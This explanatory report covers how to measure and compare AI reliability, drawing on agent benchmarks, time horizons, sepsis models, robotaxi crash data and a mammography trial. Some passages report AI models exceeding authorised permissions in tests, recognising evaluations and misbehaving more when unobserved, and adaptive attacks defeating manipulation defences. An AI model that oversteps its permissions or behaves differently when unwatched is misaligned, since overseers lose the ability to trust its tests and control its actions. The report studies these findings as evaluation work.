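Each model attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data. After each attempt they asked the model how confident it was, and they used another AI model to look for broken rules. Twelve metrics summarise the results:

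| | The metrics | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | same outcome; same kinds of action; same order of actions; similar cost | Outcomes varied a lot; models chose similar actions but in different orders |
| Robustness | accuracy kept after tool faults, changed formats and reworded instructions | Most models coped well with faults and formats; rewording hurt many of them |
| Predictability | calibration; discrimination; Brier score, which combines the two | Calibration improved clearly; discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
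| Safety | share of tasks without a broken rule; severity of the breaches | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach |

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. The results on rewording are the biggest problem for anyone who relies on a single test score, because a model could recover from a broken tool and still do worse when a customer wrote "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and does not always pick the same one.

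On GAIA, calibration had improved, but some of the most recent models had worse discrimination than earlier ones.

The study gives a better picture of how models fail than of how often they will fail at a particular job. Five successes in five attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% on that task, and solving all 26 airline tasks once would be compatible with a rate of about 11% on similar tasks. Running the same 26 tasks ten times would be weaker evidence about that rate than running 260 different tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one software setup per benchmark, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Their most general finding, that a higher score need not mean steadier behaviour, seems safer to rely on than any single number.

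### When the rate stops applying

Even a precise estimate describes only the system and conditions that were tested. The software company Epic supplied American hospitals with a model that warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported a score of 0.76 to 0.83 for how well the model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found a score of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert level the researchers examined, the model would have flagged 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis.

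Part of the problem was deciding which predictions to count. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues found that the model's discrimination was 0.87 when they included predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they included only those made before a patient first met the criteria for sepsis. The later predictions looked good partly because doctors had already begun to test and treat the patient, and the model could use these signs that they suspected sepsis. Epic disputed the Michigan study, but in 2022 it released a reworked version of the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

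A failure rate can change just because the mix of cases changes. Suppose the invented AI gets 1% of routine cases wrong and 6% of unusual ones, and a fifth of all cases are unusual. Its overall error rate is 2%. If a change in the law doubles the share of unusual cases, the rate rises to 3%, even though the AI is the same. An agency that had recorded the two rates separately could predict this rise, but not the error rate on a kind of case that the test had never included.

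The AI itself may also change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether models exceed their permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards of the released product, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. (By the rule of three, even a clean record over 100 attempts would allow a failure rate of up to 3%.) The newer version did much better on this test but could as easily be worse on some other task, so one version's failure rate is a poor guide to the next version's. The system can also fail in new ways while the model stays the same. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, which the language model presents as current and a technician follows. No single part has obviously failed, and a test of the language model alone would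 have missed the problem.

An ordinary error rate does not show how often attackers will succeed, because they do not send random cases. If an AI wrongly approves 1 in 1,000 fraudulent applications, a fraudster who can vary the wording and try 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then reuse whatever worked. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attempts to manipulate language models. Most of the original evaluations had reported almost no successful attacks, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. An agency that faces attackers therefore needs a separate test by people who are trying to make the AI fail, and should not average the result into its ordinary error rate.

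Finally, an AI may behave differently in tests than in use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell test transcripts from real ones. The best model had a discrimination of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. A model that recognises a test may not act on this, but there is some evidence that models do. In an experiment reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), researchers suppressed the model's internal signals of being in a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent. Adding more test cases doesn't help, because they would all have the same bias. Running the AI unannounced on real cases, without acting on its answers, is a better check because there are far fewer signs of a test for it to recognise.

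### Longer tasks

A failure rate measured on short tasks is a poor guide to the failure rate on long ones. If an AI had an independent 2% chance of error at each decision, it would complete only about 36% of jobs that required 50 correct decisions in a row.

The best-known measurements of how an AI's success rate changes with task length come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled professionals on a set of mostly software tasks and has an AI attempt each task six times. It then fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the time people needed. The *50% time horizon* is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the *80% time horizon* is the human time at which it is 80%. Both measure the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI can work,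 since the AI is usually several times faster than a person.

A model's 50% and 80% time horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's December 2025 figures for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Horizons have grown very quickly since then. Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. METR published newer results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

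Time horizons are much less precise than they look. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was about 12 hours. The estimates are imprecise partly because there are few long tasks and partly because the human times are uncertain. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) used measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the speed of progress is better established than the horizons themselves.

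For high-stakes work, even an 80% success rate is far too low. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, for which reliable human times are hard to get. A few broken tasks would also distort the result. If 1% of the tasks were impossible because of a design mistake, a perfect AI would score 99%.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed a way to extrapolate in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* If an AI has the same chance of fatal error in every minute of a task (a *constant hazard*), its success rate halves with each additional 50% horizon:

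chance of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ 50% horizon)

If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An AI that succeeded half the time on 40-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to 35 minutes. One would expect a constant hazard if a long task consists of many steps and a mistake in any of them spoils the whole task.

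Several findings count against this constant-hazard model. It predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, more than three times METR's estimate of 27. It also implies that tasks of equal length are equally risky, yet METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results only on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, even though a 30-minute task leaves 15 times as much time for errors. Ord himself noted that people's success rate falls more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict, perhaps because people catch and correct their mistakes.

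At high reliability, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. For Claude Opus 4.5, Ord's constant-hazard model gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while a curve of METR's type, drawn through its 50% and 80% figures, gives about 7 seconds. Ord's model is a useful warning that tasks must be much shorter for 99% reliability than for 50%, but neither curve is strong enough evidence to justify handing over work that needs 99%.

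Horizons also shrink on real work, which is messier than METR's self-contained tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's AI agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring the training of models to 25% for writing some of the code that runs them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark for current models are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

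Some of that gap comes from different human times, because METR's professionals were new to the tasks and an expert on the job may be up to ten times faster. That would leave a factor of three or four to explain. Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar shortfall when it gave six leading models some of its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

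### What a reliability claim should state

Pan and colleagues argue that a claim about reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, the operating conditions and the evidence. The definition should cover wrong results and unacceptable ways of reaching a result, such as taking an unauthorised action or breaching privacy. The conditions should include the intended users, the tools, and any expected changes or attacks. The evidence should combine tests before release with monitoring afterwards, and the claim should list the changes that would make it expire. If an AI can update itself, each lasting update counts as a new version that needs requalifying. When it isn't known how much a system was used, they use incident reports to learn about causes but not to calculate failure rates.

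The hypothetical agency might claim that version 3 of its AI, with its current instructions, decided 1,000 cases drawn at random from last year's, and that specialists judged 20 of the decisions wrong. This gives an interval of 1.2% to 3.1% for the failure rate. The claim would no longer apply if the agency adopted a new version, the law changed, or unusual cases became markedly more common.

Monitoring could reveal unannounced changes, but only slowly. Suppose that specialists recheck 100 random decisions a month and raise the alarm if they find six or more errors. At a true error rate of 2%, they would raise a false alarm about once in five years. If the rate jumped to 5%, they would have only a 38% chance of detecting the change in any given month. Their chance of detecting it would reach 77% after three months, but by then the AI would have made about 125 wrong decisions.

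## Comparing the AI with people and other alternatives

The invented agency needs to measure its panel's failure rate as carefully as its AI's. Suppose the panel's 1% is the share of its decisions overturned on appeal, while the AI's 2% comes from a test in which specialists checked every answer. If only half of the panel's wrong decisions lead to a successful appeal, the panel also gets 2% wrong. Its expected cost is then €1,300 a case instead of €800, and the AI, at €1,005, is the better choice.

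To avoid this mistake, the agency should make sure that the AI's failures and the panel's are equally likely to be detected. It should give the AI and the panel the same cases, or random draws from the same pool, since a panel that receives harder cases will look worse than it is. The same judges should apply the same definition of failure to all answers, preferably without knowing which came from the AI. They should sort errors into the same severity classes, because 100 wrongful refusals may do more harm than 200 short delays.

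### The alternative people would actually get

Comparing the AI with the panel, even fairly, is of little use if people wouldn't otherwise get the panel. This table compares the AI, at €1,005 a case, with four alternatives. All the figures are invented, and an error still costs €50,000.

| Who or what would decide instead | Error rate | Running cost | Expected cost per case | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
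| An ordinary caseworker | 3% | €60 | €1,560 | AI |
| The specialist panel | 1% | €300 | €800 | Panel |
| A newer conventional program | 1.8% | €10 | €910 | Program |
| Nobody | – | €0 | €1,500, from the delay | AI |

The real alternative to the AI may also be a mixture. Suppose the panel has time for only 4,000 of the 10,000 cases and caseworkers decide the rest, all at their usual error rates. That arrangement costs €12.56 million a year. Giving every case to the AI would cost less, €10.05 million, even though the panel would be cheaper than the AI if it could decide every case. Keeping the panel for its 4,000 cases and replacing only the caseworkers with the AI would reduce the cost further, to €9.23 million.

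Where the alternative is no service, an AI can be worth using even if it is clearly worse than a specialist. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews research on AI in diagnosis, including a trial of an AI system that checked 900 people with diabetes for retinopathy, an eye disease that diabetes causes. No specialist reviewed its readings. It detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. If 100 out of 1,000 people had retinopathy, such a system would miss about 13 of them and send about 84 people without the disease to a specialist unnecessarily. Those 13 misses might rule it out if a good eye doctor were available, but if these people would otherwise have no examination, all 100 cases would be missed without it.

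### Robotaxis and human drivers

Self-driving taxis, or robotaxis, provide some of the best data on how an AI compares with people at a dangerous task. The largest operator, Waymo, publishes the miles its cars drive without a human driver. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million such miles in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's *Safety Impact* compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

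| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row implies about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

Waymo had already published a peer-reviewed analysis of its first 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. It reported 79% fewer injury crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Waymos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) also divided the crashes into 11 types. Compared with human drivers, the largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, at 96%, and no type was significantly more common.

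The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit organisation, independently studied about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars from 2021 to 2024. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that, compared with human drivers, the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people report to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent overall.

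These three results are not fully independent. IIHS's 50 million miles are largely the ones that Kusano and colleagues studied, and Waymo's latest figures include them too. All three also rely on Waymo's own mileage data. IIHS has therefore checked Waymo's analysis more than its driving.

### Correcting for unreported crashes

Directly comparing the crash records of robotaxis and human drivers would be very unfair to robotaxis. Until 2025, American rules required robotaxi operators to report even trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to report only injuries and damage above a threshold, often $1,000. They also leave about half of all crashes and about a third of injury crashes unreported.

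Waymo adjusts for this by raising the human crash rate. It uses an estimate from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. It therefore counts every 100 reported crashes as about 147 (100 ÷ 0.68). Without this correction, the human injury rate would be about 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The estimate is national, and reporting habits may differ in Waymo's cities. But Waymo does not apply it to crashes with airbags or serious injuries, so those results don't depend on it.

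IIHS lowers the robotaxi rate instead. Its researchers read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted every crash in which an airbag opened, for example, but not a crash in which somebody complained of pain and then left. They kept 22% of the crashes, 64 of which involved driverless Waymo cars. Those 64 amount to 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, as Smart Cities Dive reports.

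Other researchers might have counted different crashes as police-reportable. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had an AI model apply a similar written rule, and it kept 26.8% of crashes where IIHS had kept 21.6%. If Waymo's count rose in that proportion, its advantage would fall from 68% to about 61%. Waymo would have needed about 203 police-reportable crashes instead of 64 to lose its advantage, so a few doubtful judgments would not change the overall result.

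Crash rates also depend on whether crashes or vehicles are counted. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure. Comparing it with the 1.9 figure would make the robotaxis look almost 80% worse than they are.

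Some measures of crash severity also mean different things for people and robotaxis. Companies send a tow truck whenever a robotaxi cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight, so a tow is weaker evidence of serious damage than it would be for a car driven by a person. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the self-driving car needed a tow, and 159 in which the other vehicle did.

A percentage reduction depends on the local human drivers as much as on the AI. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Its own injury crash rates in the two cities are fairly similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49. Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of a city where its cars drive most, because busy central districts have more crashes. This makes the comparison fairer, but the result then depends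 on how well Waymo models local risk. The weighting may explain part of the gap between Waymo's 90% for San Francisco and IIHS's 35%, though IIHS also counted crashes without injuries and studied an earlier period.

### Is the average driver the right comparison?

Most objections to these studies concern the human drivers used for comparison. One is that Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways during the IIHS study, while freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Waymo, now being tested in Philly, has a safer track record* (2026). Waymo's own analyses exclude freeways for human drivers too, so they are fair for ordinary streets but provide no evidence about freeways. Waymo says it will report on freeways separately once it has driven enough miles there.

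Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car, so some of their advantage might come from better brakes and warning systems. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues), suggests that this effect is small. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo had 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars. However, "newest" meant model years 2018 to 2021, and cars have improved since then.

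The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on traffic as it is, and that the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo does have a computer model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the road, but it uses the model to test how its software handles dangerous situations, not to estimate crash rates.

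The right comparison depends on who is choosing. A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis should compare them with the average driver, because drunk drivers are part of the traffic that robotaxis might replace. A good driver who never drinks should compare them with similar drivers. But Waymo's advantage is too large to be easily explained by impaired driving. If impaired drivers caused half of all injury crashes and drove none of the miles, the remaining drivers would have about 1.9 injury crashes per million miles, nearly three times Waymo's rate. To be as safe as a Waymo car, a careful driver would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average driver's.

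Deaths are still too rare to compare. At the average American rate, human drivers would have had about three in the distance Waymo has covered. Waymo therefore reports fatal crashes and serious injuries as one combined figure. It also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. The drop in serious injuries is better evidence because it comes from real roads. The simulation contains only crashes that people had, so it cannot test for new kinds of fatal mistake that an AI might make.

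Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, which further complicates the comparison. Jang found that the robotaxi was empty in 52% of driverless crashes. Among the more severe crashes, somebody was injured in 44% of those with a passenger in the robotaxi and 14% of those without one, compared with 66% of crashes among human drivers. Jang attributes about 42% of the difference in injuries per crash to empty cars. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone involved, and that crashes in which airbags open, which they do whether or not anyone is in the car, have fallen just as much. The drop in airbag crashes is good evidence that Waymo's cars avoid crashes and don't just have fewer people in them to hurt.

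The harm involved in providing a ride includes crashes on empty trips. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, it would have 1.34 injury crashes for every million miles with a passenger. This would still be 64% below the human rate, compared with 82% when all miles are counted. Taxi drivers also cover many miles between passengers, so they may be the fairest comparison for somebody ordering a ride. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared driverless cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco, when Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles there. Waymo says there are still no public data for comparing it with taxi drivers by crash severity.

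On ordinary streets in its present cities, Waymo's cars are very probably much safer than the average human driver. This comparison covers the whole service, since the cars can ask remote staff for help. We cannot assume the same of other companies' robotaxis, because those companies do not publish their driverless mileage and IIHS could not calculate their crash rates without it.

### Mammography: two ways of working

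In the robotaxi studies, researchers had to adjust records that different people had kept for different purposes. A randomised trial avoids much of this work by assigning people to the options at random. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a computer randomly assigned each woman to one of two ways of reading her mammograms (breast X-rays) after staff had taken them.

In the control group, two radiologists read every woman's scans without AI, and the second could see the first one's assessment, as is normal in that part of Sweden. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of all examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In earlier studies, 87% to 90% of the cancers detected by screening were in the top-scoring tenth, so a second reader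 should be most useful there.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the radiologists could see the AI's scores. At scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists looked at only after reading the examination without the marks. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, they had instructions to call the woman back unless the alarm was obviously false.

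*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. *Interval cancers* are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The table also uses counts from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026).

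| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group had a 12% lower rate of interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so chance could explain the difference. The researchers had set out to show that the new method was not much worse. Because it would save so much work, they had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, and the 18% upper bound is just below that limit.

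The difference in the share of cancers found is statistically significant, but it is harder to interpret. The trial assigned women to the groups at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of cancers. Yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. They found 76 more at screening and only 11 fewer afterwards. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been diagnosed after the two-year follow-up, so finding them early is valuable. Others might never have caused any trouble, and treating those does harm. Both kinds raise the AI group's share of cancers found, because a cancer counts as missed only if doctors diagnose it between screening and the end of follow-up. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither such overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

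The trial does not show how well the AI would do alone, because at least one radiologist read every examination and the AI never cleared a woman or called her back by itself. The researchers compared two ways of working that differed in the number of readers, the scores and the marks on the images, so they cannot tell how much each difference contributed. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

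This is the right comparison for a hospital choosing between these two ways of working, because nobody could have predicted the result from separate error rates for the AI and the radiologists. Sánchez describes a trial of diagnostic reasoning in which the language model GPT-4 scored 92% alone. Physicians who could consult it scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% scored by those who could not.

A hospital elsewhere would have to check whether its own alternative to the AI is the same as the trial's. Radiologists in MASAI did 44% fewer readings because most mammograms in the AI group had no second reader. American screening normally has only one reader (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026, *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*), so there is no second reading to cut. The trial also used one AI system and one type of X-ray machine, and 14 of its 16 radiologists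 had more than five years' experience. Less experienced readers might gain more from the AI's marks or depend on them too much.

### How people misjudge the comparison

Even with fair figures, people do not always choose the option that makes fewer mistakes. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people who had seen an algorithm make errors tended to abandon it for a human forecaster, even when the human did worse. Researchers call this *algorithm aversion*. *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) reports that later studies found the same in many settings, but not all. People sometimes prefer an algorithm when a task seems objective, and are more willing to use one whose output they can adjust.

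Erlei and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether an AI's errors at one task discourage people from using it for another. They asked 611 people in the United States and Britain to play farmers and predict how much water two crops needed, given the sunshine, temperature and wind. Participants received a useful hint for the easy crop, to concentrate on the wind and ignore the temperature, but had to find their own rule for the hard one.

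Each participant first saw 20 examples with the AI's predictions and errors, and made 10 practice predictions. They then made 10 paid predictions, and could hand over either crop to the AI each time. The closer the prediction they used was to the right answer, the more they could earn. For some participants the AI made the best possible predictions for both crops, while for others it made large errors on one of them.

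When the AI was good at both crops, its predictions for the easy one were off by about 2.5 units, while people's were off by about 8 or 9. People still handed only about half of their easy predictions to the AI, 46% in one version of the experiment and 52% in the other, which had rarer but larger random disturbances. When the AI was bad at the hard crop, these shares fell to 35% and 41%, although it was still just as good at the easy one.

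The results were different when the AI was bad at the easy crop. In the first version, participants handed over 73% of their hard predictions, not significantly fewer than the 78% they handed over when it was good at both crops. In the second version, the share rose from 71% to 82%, which the researchers had not expected. So participants did not show a general dislike of an AI that errs. Its record on one task did affect how much they used it on another, but the direction was hard to predict.

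This was an online game with small payments, and real specialists might behave differently. The two tasks were also similar enough for some participants to conclude that the AI was bad at irrigation. Still, staff at the invented agency could easily make a similar mistake. If the agency's AI also drafted letters and did it badly, they might lose faith in its decisions on cases, whatever its error rate on those cases.

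Participants were better at judging the AI when they had some idea of their own accuracy. On the easy crop, those who were more accurate than a faulty AI delegated only 10% to 20% of their predictions to it, while those who were less accurate delegated about 55%. On the hard crop, where participants had no hint of their own accuracy, they relied less on a faulty AI regardless of how accurate they were.

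The agency could therefore measure its specialists' error rate on the test cases and show it to them. It could also commit to the break-even error rate of 1.59% before anyone looks at individual mistakes. If a later version of the AI got 13 of 1,000 test cases wrong, its estimated error rate of 1.3% would make it the cheaper option, even if some of the 13 were mistakes that no specialist would make.

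## Using the AI's own confidence to pass on cases

So far the invented agency has mostly given all its cases to one decider. It can often do better by choosing case by case, because an average error rate hides how much cases differ. Suppose 80% of its cases are easy and 20% are hard:

| | Share of cases | AI's error rate | Panel's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Hard | 20% | 8% | 4% |
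| All | 100% | 2% | 1% |

Four-fifths of the errors come from the hard fifth of cases, whoever decides them.

Giving an easy case to the panel lowers the chance of an error by 0.25 percentage points. Since an error costs €50,000, this reduction is worth €125, which is less than the panel's price of €300. On a hard case, the panel lowers the chance of an error by 4 points, which is worth €2,000. The agency should therefore let the AI decide the easy cases and send the hard ones to the panel.

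### The rule for a single case

In general, the agency should pass a case on if

(AI's chance of error − alternative's chance of error) × cost of an error > price of the alternative

The AI's €5 does not appear, because the agency has already spent it by the time it knows how confident the AI is.

The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), about pattern-recognition machines that could reject a doubtful input. Chow gave rejection a fixed cost, so a machine should reject an input whenever its chance of error exceeds that cost divided by the cost of an error. With the agency's prices, the threshold is €300 ÷ €50,000 = 0.6%. But the panel makes mistakes too, so the AI should pass a case to the panel only when its chance of error exceeds the panel's by more than 0.6 percentage points.

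Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the same rule for an AI agent that can hand its work to a stronger but fallible model. The agent should hand over if its chance of being right is below

*q* − *γ* ÷ *L*

where *q* is the alternative's chance of being right, *γ* its price and *L* the cost of an error. For the agency's hard cases the threshold is 96% − 0.6% = 95.4%, and the AI is right only 92% of the time. For the easy cases it is 99.15%, and the AI reaches 99.5%. An agent that can stop halfway has a higher threshold early on, since handing over then also saves the cost of finishing. On the other hand, a little more work may reveal whether it is going to succeed. This hardly matters for an AI that costs €5 a case, but it could for one that works on a job for hours.

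If the agency passes on the hard fifth, the cost per case is

€5 + 20% × €300 + (80% × 0.5% + 20% × 4%) × €50,000 = €665

| | Wrong decisions a year | Expected cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 200 | €1,005 |
| Panel alone | 100 | €800 |
| AI, with hard cases passed to the panel | 120 | €665 |
| The same, if the panel erred on only 1% of hard cases | 60 | €365 |

Deferral saves €1.35 million a year compared with the panel alone, but it causes 20 more wrong decisions. A fixed limit of "no worse than the panel" would rule it out. Because this panel is better than the AI on both easy and hard cases, the agency could get down to 100 errors only by sending every case to the panel. That would add €2.35 million to the running costs, or €117,500 for each error avoided. A combination can make fewer errors than the panel only if the AI beats the panel on some kind of case.

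The last row of the table shows what happens if the agency mistakenly applies the panel's average error rate of 1% to the hard cases. It would expect deferral to make fewer errors than the panel alone, but would get twice as many errors as it forecast. Shaikh's basic model has the same weakness because it assumes that the alternative's chance of success does not depend on the signs of trouble the agent has seen.

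The mistake can also lead to the wrong choice. If the AI gets 3% of a certain kind of case wrong and the panel gets 2.8% wrong, handing one over saves only €100. Using the panel's overall average of 1% instead would make it appear to save €1,000.

### Telling hard cases from easy ones

The agency may not know in advance which cases are hard. Suppose it relies on the AI's confidence, and passes on the fifth of cases in which the AI is least confident. The result depends on how many of the hard cases are in that fifth:

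| Share of hard cases passed on | Error rate | Expected cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2% | €665 |
| 64% | 1.47% | €800 |
| 50% | 1.58% | €853 |
| 20% (no better than chance) | 1.8% | €965 |

Unless the AI's confidence picks out at least 64% of the hard cases, the agency would do better to use the panel for everything.

For this purpose, discrimination matters more than calibration, because poor calibration is fairly easy to repair. If past cases show that the AI is right 92% of the time when it reports 98%, the agency can read 98% as 92%. This correction does not change the order of the cases, so it cannot help an AI that is as confident about hard cases as about easy ones. Calibration does matter if the AI applies the rule itself. If it put its chance of being right on hard cases at 98% when the true figure was 92%, it would keep all of them, because 98% is above the 95.4% threshold.

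### Where a confidence score comes from

Many AI systems already calculate a probability for each possible answer, which can serve as a confidence score with almost no extra computation. In a language model, however, these probabilities are for words, so they may be low for a correct answer that could be phrased in several ways. Users can also ask a language model to give a confidence score, which works even if the supplier does not reveal the probabilities.

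Another method is to run the AI several times and check how often its answers agree. This misses any error that the AI repeats every time, and it multiplies the running cost. With five runs, the invented AI would cost €20 more per case. Each additional percentage point of hard cases caught saves €3.75 per case, so the extra runs would need to catch about five or six percentage points more to cover their cost.

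How confidence is measured may matter less than the threshold for acting on it. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) compared seven scores for deciding whether a robot should act on its guess about what a person is doing. Four came directly from the network's output probabilities. The others came from rerunning the network with random parts switched off, or from three separately trained networks. On one benchmark, the scores led to the same decision to act or defer in at least 97.8% of cases. Acting only on the most confident tenth of guesses cut the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%, while swapping one output-probability score for another changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

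In their results, the scores ranked errors reliably only once the network's accuracy reached a threshold, which ranged from 33% to 70% depending on the benchmark. The scores were also hardly better than chance at detecting kinds of activity the network had never learned. These were specialised networks, so the figures may not carry over to language models. But an agency would want its AI to pass on new kinds of cases, and confidence alone may not be enough to detect them.

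### What conformal prediction guarantees

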